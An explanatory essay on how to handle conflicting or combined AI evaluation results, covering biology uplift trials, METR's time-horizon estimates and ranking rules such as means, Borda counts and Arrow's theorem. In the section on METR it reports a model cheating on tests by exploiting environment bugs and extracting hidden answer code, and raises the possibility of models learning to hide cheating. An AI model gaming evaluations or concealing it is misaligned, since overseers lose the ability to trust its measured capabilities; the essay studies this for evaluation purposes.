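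Newer trials do not settle the matter. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether a version of the company's Beam model helps novices plan the reconstruction of a virus better than Kimi K3, another recent model, does. The result was not statistically significant, and participants did no laboratory work. The trial also compared Beam with another model instead of the internet, so even a clear result would not have shown whether Beam helps novices more than the internet does. Reflection says that its laboratory trials are at an early stage. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which tabulates human trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, lists two earlier laboratory trials, with only eight and ten participants. Nobody appears to have published a completed laboratory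 trial of 2026 models.

### Three scores from one set of runs

Results can also seem to conflict when one team tests one model once. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June on a set of software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A horizon of 11 hours therefore refers to the person's working time, not how long the model runs.

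GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

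| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task that takes a person eight hours. It succeeds honestly in four, fails honestly in two and cheats in four. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the evaluator leaves those attempts out and 80% if cheating counts as success. Only the first rule would lead the evaluator to conclude that the task is too long for the model to complete half the time.

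Averaging METR's three estimates gives about 117 hours, a number with no useful meaning. Averaging helps when several measurements of one quantity contain separate errors that partly cancel out. These estimates come from the same attempts and differ only in how cheating is counted. Counting it as failure gives the horizon for work done within the rules, while counting it as success gives the horizon for getting a task marked as complete by any means. An average would give cheating partial credit, though nobody has decided how much it deserves. The result would also depend on the type of average, since the geometric mean (the cube root of the three estimates multiplied together) is about 60 hours.

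Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated assumes that it would have done as well on them as on the rest. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, this overstates its ability. Excluding these attempts also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a high horizon, which helps to explain the upper limit of 11,400 hours.

METR's usual rule, by contrast, gives 11.3 hours, which may understate what the model can do, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. The 270-hour estimate is also unreliable because it extrapolates far beyond anything METR tested. The longest tasks take a person about a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

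METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It instead used OpenAI's own scores on other benchmarks and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. The conclusion is reasonable, but the trend is weak evidence against a sudden jump, because relying on it means assuming that progress will continue at the usual pace. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

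The cheating is also evidence about the model's propensities, though not obviously a reason for more concern. METR took some reassurance from how openly the model misbehaved, since it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If a later model cheated much less, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to hide its cheating.

### Sound results that do not join up

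The five checks also apply when two results seem to support each other. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that two well-supported claims do not automatically combine into a well-supported conclusion. He uses "projectibility" to mean whether evidence about observed cases justifies a particular claim about unobserved ones.

In an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, every emerald examined so far fits both the hypothesis that emeralds are green and the hypothesis that they are green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. The observations alone cannot show which hypothesis to apply to emeralds examined after that date. Similarly, a high score on a legal benchmark fits both the claim that a model reasons well about law and the narrower claim that it answers legal questions well when given the relevant documents. The two claims lead to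 different predictions when a lawyer asks the model to find the documents itself.

Reynolds wants evaluators to describe the start and end of every inference in five fields: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. If one study's conclusion is to serve as the next study's starting point, the fields must match, or someone must show that the difference is harmless. For the biology results, they look like this:

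| | Virology test of GPT-5.5 | Novices on computer tasks | Novices in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | One pre-release model, content filters off | Novices with several models | Novices with several models, classifiers off |
| Population | 322 virology questions | Eight sets of biology tasks | Five laboratory tasks |
| Conditions | Questions go straight to the model | Up to 13 hours on the longest tasks | Eight weeks in an equipped laboratory |
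| Outcome | Share of questions correct | Accuracy of the novice's answers | Completion of the core tasks |
| Period | April 2026 | 2025 | June to August 2025 |

A developer and a critic could reach opposite conclusions about the developer's 2026 model by citing real results and overlooking the mismatches in the table. The developer might argue that the model is safe despite its virology score, because a trial found that such models don't help beginners in the laboratory. The critic might argue that it is dangerous, because it beats every expert and models make novices four times as accurate.

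Sometimes two studies measure entirely different things. In an invented example from Reynolds, one study finds that a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it has the documents. Another finds that lawyers catch 99% of fabricated citations in memos drafted by a product that searches for its own documents. If the product overlooks a crucial case in 20% of memos, and the lawyers check only the citations they see, a fifth of the final memos will be defective. Both figures are still true, but neither study measured how often the product misses cases.

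The harder problem arises when the fields match and the inference fails anyway. Suppose researchers know how often each drafting system makes errors and how often lawyers catch errors overall. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D the state of its draft and Z the state of the memo after review. The chance of each final result for a given benchmark score is then

P(Z | B) = sum over d of P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

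The first term on the right is the chance that review leads to that result, given both the draft and the system's benchmark score. The researchers know only the average over all systems, P(Z | D). They can use this average instead if, once they know the state of the draft, the benchmark score doesn't help them predict whether review will succeed.

Applying lawyers' average rate of catching errors to every AI system can wrongly predict which system will leave more bad memos after review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system with a high benchmark score makes errors in 10 of 100 drafts and a low-scoring system in 40 of 100. Lawyers catch 45 of these 50 errors, or 90%. Applying that average to both systems predicts that one bad memo will remain from the high-scoring system and four from the low-scoring one. But the high-scoring system might leave out relevant cases, which are hard to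 notice, while the low-scoring system invents citations, which are easy to check. The lawyers might then catch five of the first system's ten errors and all 40 of the second's, leaving five bad memos from the high-scoring system and none from the low-scoring one.

Biological risk could have the same problem. A more capable model might make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes might be harder for a beginner to spot. Multiplying the average effects of two studies would miss this.

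No two studies match perfectly, so someone could use Reynolds's checklist to reject any inference they dislike. Reynolds limits this by asking evaluators to name plausible reasons why a difference would change the result. In the biology case, one such reason is that wrong DNA sequences and reagents held people back in the 2025 trial, and Hong and colleagues report that newer systems specialised for biology make fewer of these errors. The change of model is therefore a serious gap.

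### Resolving a conflict, reporting both results or running a new test

An evaluator should try to resolve a conflict when both results pass the five checks, cannot both be true and would lead to different decisions. They can look for the mistake by, for example, grading the same answers again or repeating the run with the same settings. Sometimes the claim to reject is obvious. Reynolds describes companies that advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented facts or sources) because the tools search a trusted database. Independent researchers then found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries to two leading tools. The claim and the measurement concern the same products and the same kind of error, and the companies had published no evidence of their own, so an evaluator should reject the companies' claim.

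A report should include both results when the two methods measure different things that matter to the decision. A release report on biological risk, for example, should give the virology score and the trial result, and state the model, users and scoring rule for each. Multiplying or averaging them would hide information that readers need. A report should likewise give more than one time horizon when a model cheats often. The figure from METR's usual rule is a sensible headline because METR adopted the rule before seeing this model's results, but readers also need the other figures and the rate of cheating.

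A report can present both results and still draw conclusions. Reynolds classifies each claim as supported, defeated or unresolved, using a rule fixed in advance. In his invented example, a law firm accepts defects in at most 3% of reviewed memos. One defect in 200 memos supports the claim that the true rate is below 3%, because the upper 95% confidence limit is 2.35%. Two defects leave the claim unresolved, because the limit is 3.11%, and eighteen defeat it. By a similar standard, the claim that mid-2025 models at least quadruple a beginner's odds of success in the laboratory is defeated, at least for the tasks in the trial. The claim that they double the odds is unresolved, and so is any claim about 2026 models.

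If a decision depends on an unresolved claim, researchers need a new test. Repeating the laboratory trial at the same size would not help much. With a 6.6% success rate in the internet group, researchers would need more than 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Giving people more time or scoring partial progress could reduce that number, although partial progress is a less direct measure of the outcome that matters. To measure the time horizon better, METR could close the loopholes that the model exploited and add longer tasks. Running more attempts at the existing tasks would not fix the scoring problem.

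Before running a new test, decision-makers can agree on what each result would mean. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the wet lab trial showed a fivefold uplift. It also reports that their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial results and each other's forecasts. Opinions can converge for social reasons, but a test that narrows disagreement among informed people is probably more useful than another benchmark on which models beat the experts.

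The METR post on the laboratory trial proposes running such trials about every six months and using benchmarks in between. The trial cost $1.9 million, while creating the benchmarks VCT and LAB-Bench cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Staff are harder to find than money, since the trial took four people more than a year. The post says the plan works only if a developer can tighten safeguards after release. The developer of an open-weight model can't do that, so it needs the new trial's result before release.

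## Combining several metrics into one ranking

Evaluators should keep sound tests that measure separate parts of safety, but a company that wants an AI agent can usually choose only one model, and different models lead on different tests. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, runs a public tracker of 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking (exploiting loopholes to score well without really doing the task), at 0.8%. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted prompt injection best, with attackers compromising it 2.3% of the time. A buyer who cares about both problems needs an aggregation rule, which turns several scores or rankings into one overall result.

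### Five rules and one pair of models

In an invented example, evaluators score two models from 0 to 100 on two metrics, with higher scores for safer behaviour. Model A gets 95 for refusing harmful requests and 50 for resisting prompt injection. Model B gets 70 for both.

| Rule | How it works | Model A | Model B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Add the scores and divide by the number of metrics | 72.5 | 70 | A |
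| Geometric mean | Multiply the scores and take the root (the square root for two metrics) | 68.9 | 70 | B |
| Minimum | Keep only the lowest score | 50 | 70 | B |
| Average rank | Rank the models on each metric and average the ranks | 1.5 | 1.5 | Tie |
| Pairwise majority | For each pair of models, count the metrics on which each one wins | 1 win | 1 win | Tie |

Benchmarks usually combine metrics by taking their arithmetic mean. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) calls the principle behind this "unspoken", because benchmark designers rarely defend it, and proposes using voting rules instead.

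A rule is compensatory if a good score on one metric can make up for a bad score on another. The arithmetic mean is fully compensatory, since a point gained on any metric makes up for a point lost on any other, while the minimum is not compensatory at all. The geometric mean is partly compensatory. A model with 50 for prompt injection needs 90 for refusal to match model B's arithmetic mean, but 98 to match its geometric mean. With 45 for prompt injection, it could not match B's geometric mean even with a perfect refusal score. A zero on any metric makes the geometric mean zero.

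Average rank and pairwise majority also let a good score on one metric make up for a bad score on another, but they count wins and ignore their size. Suppose the evaluators add a privacy metric, on which A gets 75 and B gets 70. A now beats B on two of the three metrics, so it ranks first under both rules. It would still rank first if its prompt injection score fell from 50 to 5.

The best rule depends on how the weaknesses cause harm. If ordinary users send both kinds of request at random, the expected number of failures depends on the average failure rate, so a mean weighted by how often each kind of request occurs is the right summary. If an attacker can look for the weakest point, the minimum is a better guide. But the minimum ignores everything except the worst score, so a model with 50 on both metrics would tie with model A, and the worst score may come from the least accurate test.

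### How a change of scale changes the winner

Now suppose the refusal test is scored out of 50 instead of 100. Model A's refusal score becomes 47.5 and model B's becomes 35. The prompt injection scores stay the same.

| Rule | Refusal scored out of 100 | Refusal scored out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | A wins, 72.5 to 70 | B wins, 52.5 to 48.75 |
| Geometric mean | B wins, 70 to 68.9 | B wins, 49.5 to 48.7 |
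| Minimum | B wins, 70 to 50 | A wins, 47.5 to 35 |

Two of the three rules now give a different winner, although neither model has changed. For the arithmetic mean, halving a metric's scale has the same effect on the ranking as halving its weight. The weights are a choice, even when they are equal. A is 25 points ahead on refusal and 20 points behind on prompt injection, so it wins only if refusal gets more than 4/9 of the total weight.

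Averaging scores can give one test much more influence than another on a ranking, even when every score is a percentage. If all the models score between 97 and 99 on one test and between 20 and 90 on another, the second test will almost entirely decide the order of their means. Zhang and Hardt (2024) make this criticism of averaged benchmarks in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*. They add that even when two tasks have similar scales, improvement may be easier on one of them, which gives developers an incentive to work on that task to raise their mean.

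Developers can exploit the way a ranking combines metrics. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats deliberately training on a benchmark's data as a way to manipulate the overall ranking, similar to manipulating an election. If the ranking uses the arithmetic mean of the scores, a developer would train on whichever test is easiest to improve. If it uses the minimum score, only training on the model's worst test would help.

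Multiplying a metric by a constant doesn't change which model wins on the geometric mean, because both models' results change by the same factor. However, the winner can change when evaluators report failure rates instead of success rates. Model A fails 5% of the time on one test and 50% on the other, while model B fails 30% of the time on both. The geometric mean of the failure rates is 15.8% for A and 30% for B, so A wins, whereas B won in the first table on the geometric mean of the success rates from the same results. Evaluators report safety results both ways, so anyone who uses a geometric mean should say which rates they used and why.

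### Using ranks instead of scores

Zhang and Hardt call a benchmark cardinal if it combines scores and ordinal if it uses only the order of the models on each task. Stretching a task's scale doesn't change the order of the models, so it doesn't affect the ranking in an ordinal benchmark.

Many ordinal benchmarks use the mean win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins, averaged over all tasks. This gives the same ranking as the Borda count, a voting rule that the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda described in 1781, and as the average rank. If there are n models and no ties, a model in place r on a task beats n − r of the n − 1 others. So

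mean win rate = (n − average rank) / (n − 1)

The weakness of this rule is that a model's rank depends on which other models are in the comparison. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks and three models, here called X, Y and Z, to which they add a fourth, W:

| Number of tasks | Order without W | Order with W |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z | X, Y, W, Z |
| 3 | Y, Z, X | Y, W, Z, X |
| 2 | Z, X, Y | Z, X, Y, W |

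Without model W, models X and Y tie for first place with ten wins each. X beats Y on six tasks and Z on four, while Y beats X on three tasks and Z on seven. When W is added, Y beats it on all nine tasks but X beats it on only six. Y therefore takes first place alone, even though X and Y are in the same order on every task as before.

Pairwise majority avoids this problem because it compares X and Y only with each other. X beats Y on six tasks to three whether or not W is included. But Y beats Z by seven tasks to two, and Z beats X by five to four, so no ranking agrees with all three results. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the problem for elections in 1785.

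### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule based on rankings can avoid every problem of this kind. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, apply his theorem to benchmarks by treating each metric as a voter and each model as a candidate. With at least two metrics and three models, no rule can meet all five of these conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for any combination of rankings.
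- **Social ordering:** the rule always produces a complete and consistent ranking, with ties allowed. If X is above Y and Y is above Z, then X is above Z.
- **Weak Pareto:** if X beats Y on every metric, X finishes above Y.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the final order of X and Y depends only on how they compare with each other on each metric, and not on where any other model stands.
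- **Non-dictatorship:** no single metric always decides the result, whatever the other metrics show.

Each condition seems reasonable alone, but together they conflict. Suppose the order is X, Y, Z on refusal; Y, Z, X on privacy; and Z, X, Y on honesty. Two of the three metrics favour X over Y, two favour Y over Z, and two favour Z over X, so any consistent ranking must go against at least one of these majorities. Leaving ties aside, suppose the rule puts X above Z, although X beats Z only on refusal. By independence, the rule must then put X above Z whenever X beats Z on refusal and loses to it on the other two metrics, wherever Y ranks.

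Now change the scores so that the order on refusal is X, Z, Y. On privacy and honesty, Z comes first, and X and Y follow in either order. The rule still puts X above Z, because X beats Z only on refusal, as before. Z beats Y on all three metrics, so the Pareto condition puts Z above Y. A consistent ranking must therefore put X above Y, even if Y beats X on both privacy and honesty. By independence, the rule puts X above Y whenever X beats Y on refusal. Repeating the argument for the other pairs shows that refusal decides every comparison, which makes it a dictator. Arrow's full proof also covers ties and any number of metrics.

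Every ordinal rule therefore breaks at least one condition. Average rank breaks independence, since adding W changed the order of X and Y. Pairwise majority breaks social ordering when it produces a cycle. Ranking models by refusal alone breaks non-dictatorship but meets the other four conditions.

The theorem doesn't cover the arithmetic mean, which uses scores. If the scales are fixed, adding a new model cannot change the order of two existing models' means. But to use the mean, evaluators have to assume that a point on one metric is worth a known number of points on another. This is sometimes reasonable, for example when both metrics count the same kind of harm, but it is much harder to say how many points of privacy are worth a point of resistance to prompt injection.

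### Cycles and flips in real benchmark results

Gordienko and colleagues looked for these problems in HELM MMLU, which tests 23 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU and records several metrics for each subject. On the subject of formal logic, they found a cycle among three models:

| Model | Accuracy (higher is better) | Time in seconds (lower is better) | Answer length in bytes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
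| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model therefore loses to another on two of the three metrics.

They found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects, but this overstates how often a buyer would meet one because the search was very broad. With 22 models and six metrics, there are about 30,000 ways to pick three of each, and a subject counted if any of these combinations produced a cycle. In a separate analysis, they compared groups of three to nine models, which is closer to what a buyer would do. Pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking in 93.7% of these cases, compared with 66.6% for random rankings. The share of consistent rankings under pairwise majority fell to 80.8% when they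 combined one accuracy metric with time and length.

To test the average rank, Gordienko and colleagues took the 15 most accurate models on each subject, ranked them by accuracy, time and length, and then added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, at least one pair of the original 15 changed places. On high school world history, the added model was Llama 2, which was less accurate than all the others. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered Claude 3 Opus's rank on time by one place and left GPT-3.5's unchanged. Claude 3 Opus fell from third to fifth overall, behind both Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5, even though Llama 2 is irrelevant to a choice among those three models.

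These models are long out of date, and accuracy, time and length are not safety metrics, so we can't use the figures to estimate how often cycles occur in safety tests. But cycles and flips depend only on how the models rank on each metric. They become more likely when those rankings differ, and safety benchmarks often rank the same models very differently.

### Rankings with a single peak

Arrow's theorem requires a rule to work for any combination of rankings. Gordienko and colleagues argue that this requirement is too strong, because real metrics follow patterns. They look for patterns that rule out cycles. The best known is single-peakedness, which the economist Duncan Black studied in 1948.

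Each metric can be shown as a curve over models placed along a horizontal line, with the curve higher where the model does better. The rankings are single-peaked if the models can be placed in one order that gives every curve only one peak. A curve may rise all the way, fall all the way, or rise and then fall, but it may never fall and then rise.

On the subject of human aging, the line runs from a later version of GPT-4 (1106) on the left, through an earlier version (0613), to GPT-3.5 on the right:

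| Metric | GPT-4 (1106) | GPT-4 (0613) | GPT-3.5 | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.4% | 76.2% | Falls from left to right |
| Time (lower is better) | 0.47 s | 0.41 s | 0.38 s | Rises from left to right |
| Length (lower is better) | 1.03 bytes | 1.00 bytes | 1.01 bytes | Peaks in the middle |

Each metric has a different winner, but comparing the models in pairs produces no cycle, so they can still be ranked. The earlier GPT-4 comes first because it beats the later GPT-4 on time and length, and GPT-3.5 on accuracy and length. GPT-3.5 comes second because it beats the later GPT-4 on time and length.

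When the number of metrics is odd and each has a single peak along the same ordering of models, one model beats every other on a majority of metrics. It is the model at the middle peak when the metrics are ordered by where they peak. Any model to its right loses to it on the middle metric and on every metric that peaks further left, which together make up a majority. Models to its left lose for the same reason. Black's theorem also guarantees a consistent ranking of the remaining models.

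The three models in the formal logic example can't be arranged on such a line. GPT-3.5 is worst on accuracy, GPT-4 on time and Qwen1.5 on length. Whichever model went in the middle, the curve for the metric where it is worst would dip there.

Gordienko and colleagues tested each of 83 groups of models with each of 42 groups of metrics, for a total of 3,486 settings. In 1,426 of them (40.9%), the rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects. They also checked for two other patterns that prevent cycles. In one, the metrics agree on how to split the models into better and worse groups. In the other, any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models. At least one of the three patterns held on every subject in 46.5% of settings.

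These results are less encouraging than they look, because single-peakedness was most common where evaluators need it least. It held on every subject in 99% of settings when all the metrics were versions of accuracy that differed mainly in how strictly they matched the answer, but metrics that similar would give almost the same ranking under any rule. When the metrics included time or length, the figure was 33%. Single-peakedness also became rarer with more models. On OpenML, a collection of 80 datasets for testing simpler machine-learning methods, accuracy and two measures of computing time never gave single-peaked rankings.

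Rankings from safety metrics might sometimes be single-peaked. Refusal and over-refusal scores, which tend to move in opposite directions, could fit a line from the most permissive model to the most cautious. But there is no obvious reason why resistance to prompt injection or protection of privacy would fit the same line. Evaluators would have to check, which is easy for a few models. With three models, the rankings are single-peaked if at least one model is not last in any of them.

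If the check fails, Gordienko and colleagues recommend seeing whether pairwise majority still gives a consistent ranking, as it did on 40 of the 80 OpenML datasets. If it doesn't, one model may still beat all the others, which happened on another 21. Otherwise, evaluators can report the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside it, and the buyer can choose from this shortlist by whatever matters most. In formal logic, the shortlist contains all three models. Reporting it doesn't help the buyer much, but it is more honest than naming an arbitrary winner.

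A consistent ranking can still be partly due to chance. Gordienko and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples of the HELM MMLU questions and recalculated accuracy, time and length. On average, the original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of samples, but the whole ranking stayed the same in only 75.6%.

### Diversity against stability

Zhang and Hardt had earlier found that combining very different tasks makes a benchmark's overall ranking less stable. They measured diversity by how much the tasks disagree about the order of the models, using 1 − W, where W is Kendall's measure of agreement. They then measured how much a change that should not matter could alter the overall ranking.

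For benchmarks that rank models by average rank or win rate, the change was to add weaker models. For benchmarks that average scores, it was to put random errors into the answer keys of some tasks. If half of a task's answers become random, every model's lead over the next shrinks by about half. The order on that task should stay the same, but the task counts for half as much in the mean, as refusal would if it were scored out of 50.

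In seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks of language and vision, the more the tasks disagreed, the more an irrelevant change could alter the ranking. A benchmark that repeats one task many times is perfectly stable but has no diversity. Tasks with random rankings give the most diversity and the least stability. None of the benchmarks had a better trade-off between diversity and stability than a simple mixture of these two extremes. Zhang and Hardt searched for the most damaging changes, so ordinary changes would usually do less harm. They observed the trade-off in existing benchmarks but did not prove that it holds in general.

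The four agent safety benchmarks that had a W of 0.10 would have a diversity of 0.90, close to the value for random rankings. If they behave like the benchmarks Zhang and Hardt studied, an overall ranking based on them could change a lot when someone adds a model or rescales a score. Removing the tests that disagree would make the ranking more stable, but evaluators would lose information about separate risks.

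### The AI Safety Index under other rules

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of individual models. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index's fourth edition, published in July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators, which include benchmark scores, human uplift trials, protection for whistleblowers and support for safety laws. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing.

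Seven outside experts reviewed the evidence, each grading the domains that matched their expertise. They gave letter grades on the American scale, from A+ (4.3) to F (0). The indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, so each reviewer decides which matter most. The institute averages the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, then averages the six domain scores with equal weight to get the overall score.

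The table compares the published scores with the places that two other rules, average rank and pairwise majority, would give. Those places come from the published letter grades, with equal letters counted as ties.

| Company | Overall score (mean) | Place on the mean | Lowest domain grade | Place on average rank | Place by pairwise majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | D+ | 1 | 1 |
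| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2 | D+ | 2 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 3 | D | 3 | 3 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 4 | F | 4 | 4 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 5 | F | joint 6 | 7 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 6 | F | 5 | joint 5 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 7 | F | joint 6 | joint 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 8 | F | 8 | 8 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 9 | F | 9 | 9 |

The first four places are the same under the mean, average rank and pairwise majority. Anthropic would stay first under almost any choice of weights, because it has the best or joint best letter grade in every domain. The order is less certain in the middle of the table. Z.ai is ahead of xAI on the mean, but xAI has the better grade in two domains (risk assessment and safety frameworks) and Z.ai in only one (current harms), with the same grade in the other three. The institute doesn't publish exact domain scores, which might break those ties.

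The mean seems the better rule for these two companies. xAI leads by small margins, with a D- against an F and a D against a D-. It trails by more in current harms, with an F against a C-, and reviewers cited reports that people used its chatbot Grok to undress images of people, including minors. Pairwise majority gives this larger gap the same weight as the gap between a D and a D-.

Using the minimum instead of the mean would change the overall grades more than the order of the companies. No company would get above a D+, because even the leaders did badly in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. With the mean, Anthropic's B+ for information sharing helps raise its overall grade to a C+. Several of that domain's ten indicators record whether a company has signed a voluntary commitment or answered the institute's survey. This information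 is useful, but it doesn't make up for the lack of a credible plan to control a dangerous system. For judging catastrophic risk, the existential safety grade is a better starting point than the overall grade.

Equal weights also give existential safety less influence than they seem to. Grades for existential safety run from F to D+, a range of about 1.3 points, while grades for governance run from F to B, a range of about 3. A difference in governance can move two companies' means more than twice as far apart as a difference in existential safety can. This is the problem of scale again, though the narrow range also reflects a real finding that none of the companies did well on existential safety.

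Outsiders can't calculate a geometric mean without the exact domain scores. If they counted every F as 0 instead, six companies would tie with an overall score of 0. This would also be inaccurate, because the reviewers' average for a domain can be above 0 and still count as an F. Mistral's five Fs and one D- would average less than 0.2 if each F were 0, but its published score is 0.33.

MLCommons, an industry consortium, grades chat models with its AILuminate benchmark. Each model gets an overall grade and a grade for each of 12 kinds of hazard, based on how often its answers violate a written standard. Most of the grades are relative to a reference system. A model is "Good" if it has between half and one and a half times as many violations as the reference system, and "Poor" if it has more than three times as many. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed threshold of less than 0.1%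 violations. If MLCommons chose a safer reference system, a model's grade could fall even if its answers stayed the same.

An overall grade based on the share of bad answers is also compensatory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test has 1,000 prompts for each of the 12 hazards and the reference system violates the standard on 2% of prompts for every hazard. A model with no violations on 11 hazards and 100 on the last has an overall rate of 0.83%, less than half the reference rate, so its overall grade would be "Very Good". But its rate on the last hazard is 10%, five times the reference rate, which is "Poor". A buyer who saw only the overall grade would miss this, so the grades for each hazard need to appear next to the overall grade.

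## Whether accuracy, robustness and coverage can be traded off by rule

An evaluator may find that one test is the most accurate, another is the most robust, and a third covers the most risks. A company choosing between AI models has much the same problem. Philosophers have long debated whether a rule can settle similar choices between scientific theories.

Kuhn thought that two scientists could share his five values, weigh them differently, prefer different theories and both be rational. He concluded that there is no neutral algorithm for choosing theories, meaning no rule that every rational scientist would have to follow. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, points out that this could be true for two opposite reasons. There may be many acceptable algorithms and no way to single one out, which was Kuhn's view. Or there may be no acceptable algorithm at all. Okasha argues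 for this second possibility by treating each value as a voter and each theory as a candidate:

1. Each value ranks the rival theories from best to worst, with ties allowed.
2. An algorithm takes in these rankings, and nothing else, and produces one overall ranking.
3. An acceptable algorithm meets Arrow's conditions. It works for any combination of rankings, respects unanimity, ignores third theories when comparing two, and has no single value that always decides.
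4. Arrow proved that no algorithm meets all these conditions if there are three or more theories.
5. So there is no acceptable algorithm.

If many algorithms for choosing between theories are acceptable, scientists can look for further conditions to narrow them down, or accept that reasonable people use different ones. If none are acceptable, it is hard to see how anyone chooses a theory rationally.

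The theorem does not apply to a choice between two theories, where scientists could prefer the one that does better on more values. Most of Kuhn's examples involve two theories, such as oxygen and phlogiston. But Okasha doesn't think this removes the problem, because scientists also compare many climate models at once, or ask whether x causes y, y causes x, or something else causes both.

### Theories that can be ranked in only a few ways

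Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, rejects the condition that an algorithm must work for any combination of rankings. He argues that the values can rank a given set of theories in only a few ways. For example, Copernicus's astronomy needs fewer circles than Ptolemy's to explain the general pattern of the planets' movements, and no observation could have changed that. How well a theory fits the data does depend on the data, but logic still rules out some rankings. A straight line is a parabola with one parameter set to 0, so the best parabola always fits at least as well as the best line. At most 511 of the roughly 2.2 billion conceivable combinations of rankings can occur in Morreau's toy model, which has seven theories and two values.

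In *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, Okasha (2015) accepted this criticism but replied that Arrow's result also holds for many smaller sets of combinations. He reported a partial answer from the economist John Weymark, who studied the case of two values, no ties and one fixed ranking. Weymark found an algorithm that meets the remaining conditions, but also showed that one value alone always determines the ranking of at least one pair among any three theories. *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* cites later work by Nguyen reporting a proof that the remaining conditions are compatible under Morreau's restriction.

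Morreau also found a limit to his own reply. Suppose scientists want to reuse one algorithm for many sets of theories, and to treat two pairs of theories alike if both pairs compare in the same way on every value. If the theories are varied enough, one value again decides every comparison. His reply therefore works better for a single choice between particular theories than for a general rule.

### Scores that can be compared

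Okasha's own solution comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who noticed how little information Arrow's voters provide by only ranking the options. A ranking does not show how far apart two theories are on a value, or how a gap on one value compares with a gap on another. Escaping Arrow's result requires a way to compare gaps across values, as well as a way to measure them on each value.

Statisticians trade off fit against simplicity when they use the Akaike criterion to choose between curves. A curve's score is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the observed data, minus the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose a straight line has two parameters and a log-probability of −50, while a parabola has three and −49.5. The line scores higher, at −52 against −52.5. If the parabola's log-probability were −48, it would score higher than the line, at −51. The line is simpler and the parabola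 fits better in both cases, so a rule that used only these rankings would have to choose the same curve both times.

Okasha explains that scientists can compare percentage changes in values with different units, such as 10% less scope and 15% more accuracy, if each value has a natural zero and no negative scores. A rule that multiplied the two scores would favour a theory with that combination, because 0.90 × 1.15 is slightly more than 1.

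This solution leads back to Kuhn's position, because many rules use comparable scores and meet Arrow's conditions. For example, someone could subtract two points per parameter instead of one. Supporters of the Akaike criterion have arguments for subtracting one, but these depend on the aim of predicting new data well.

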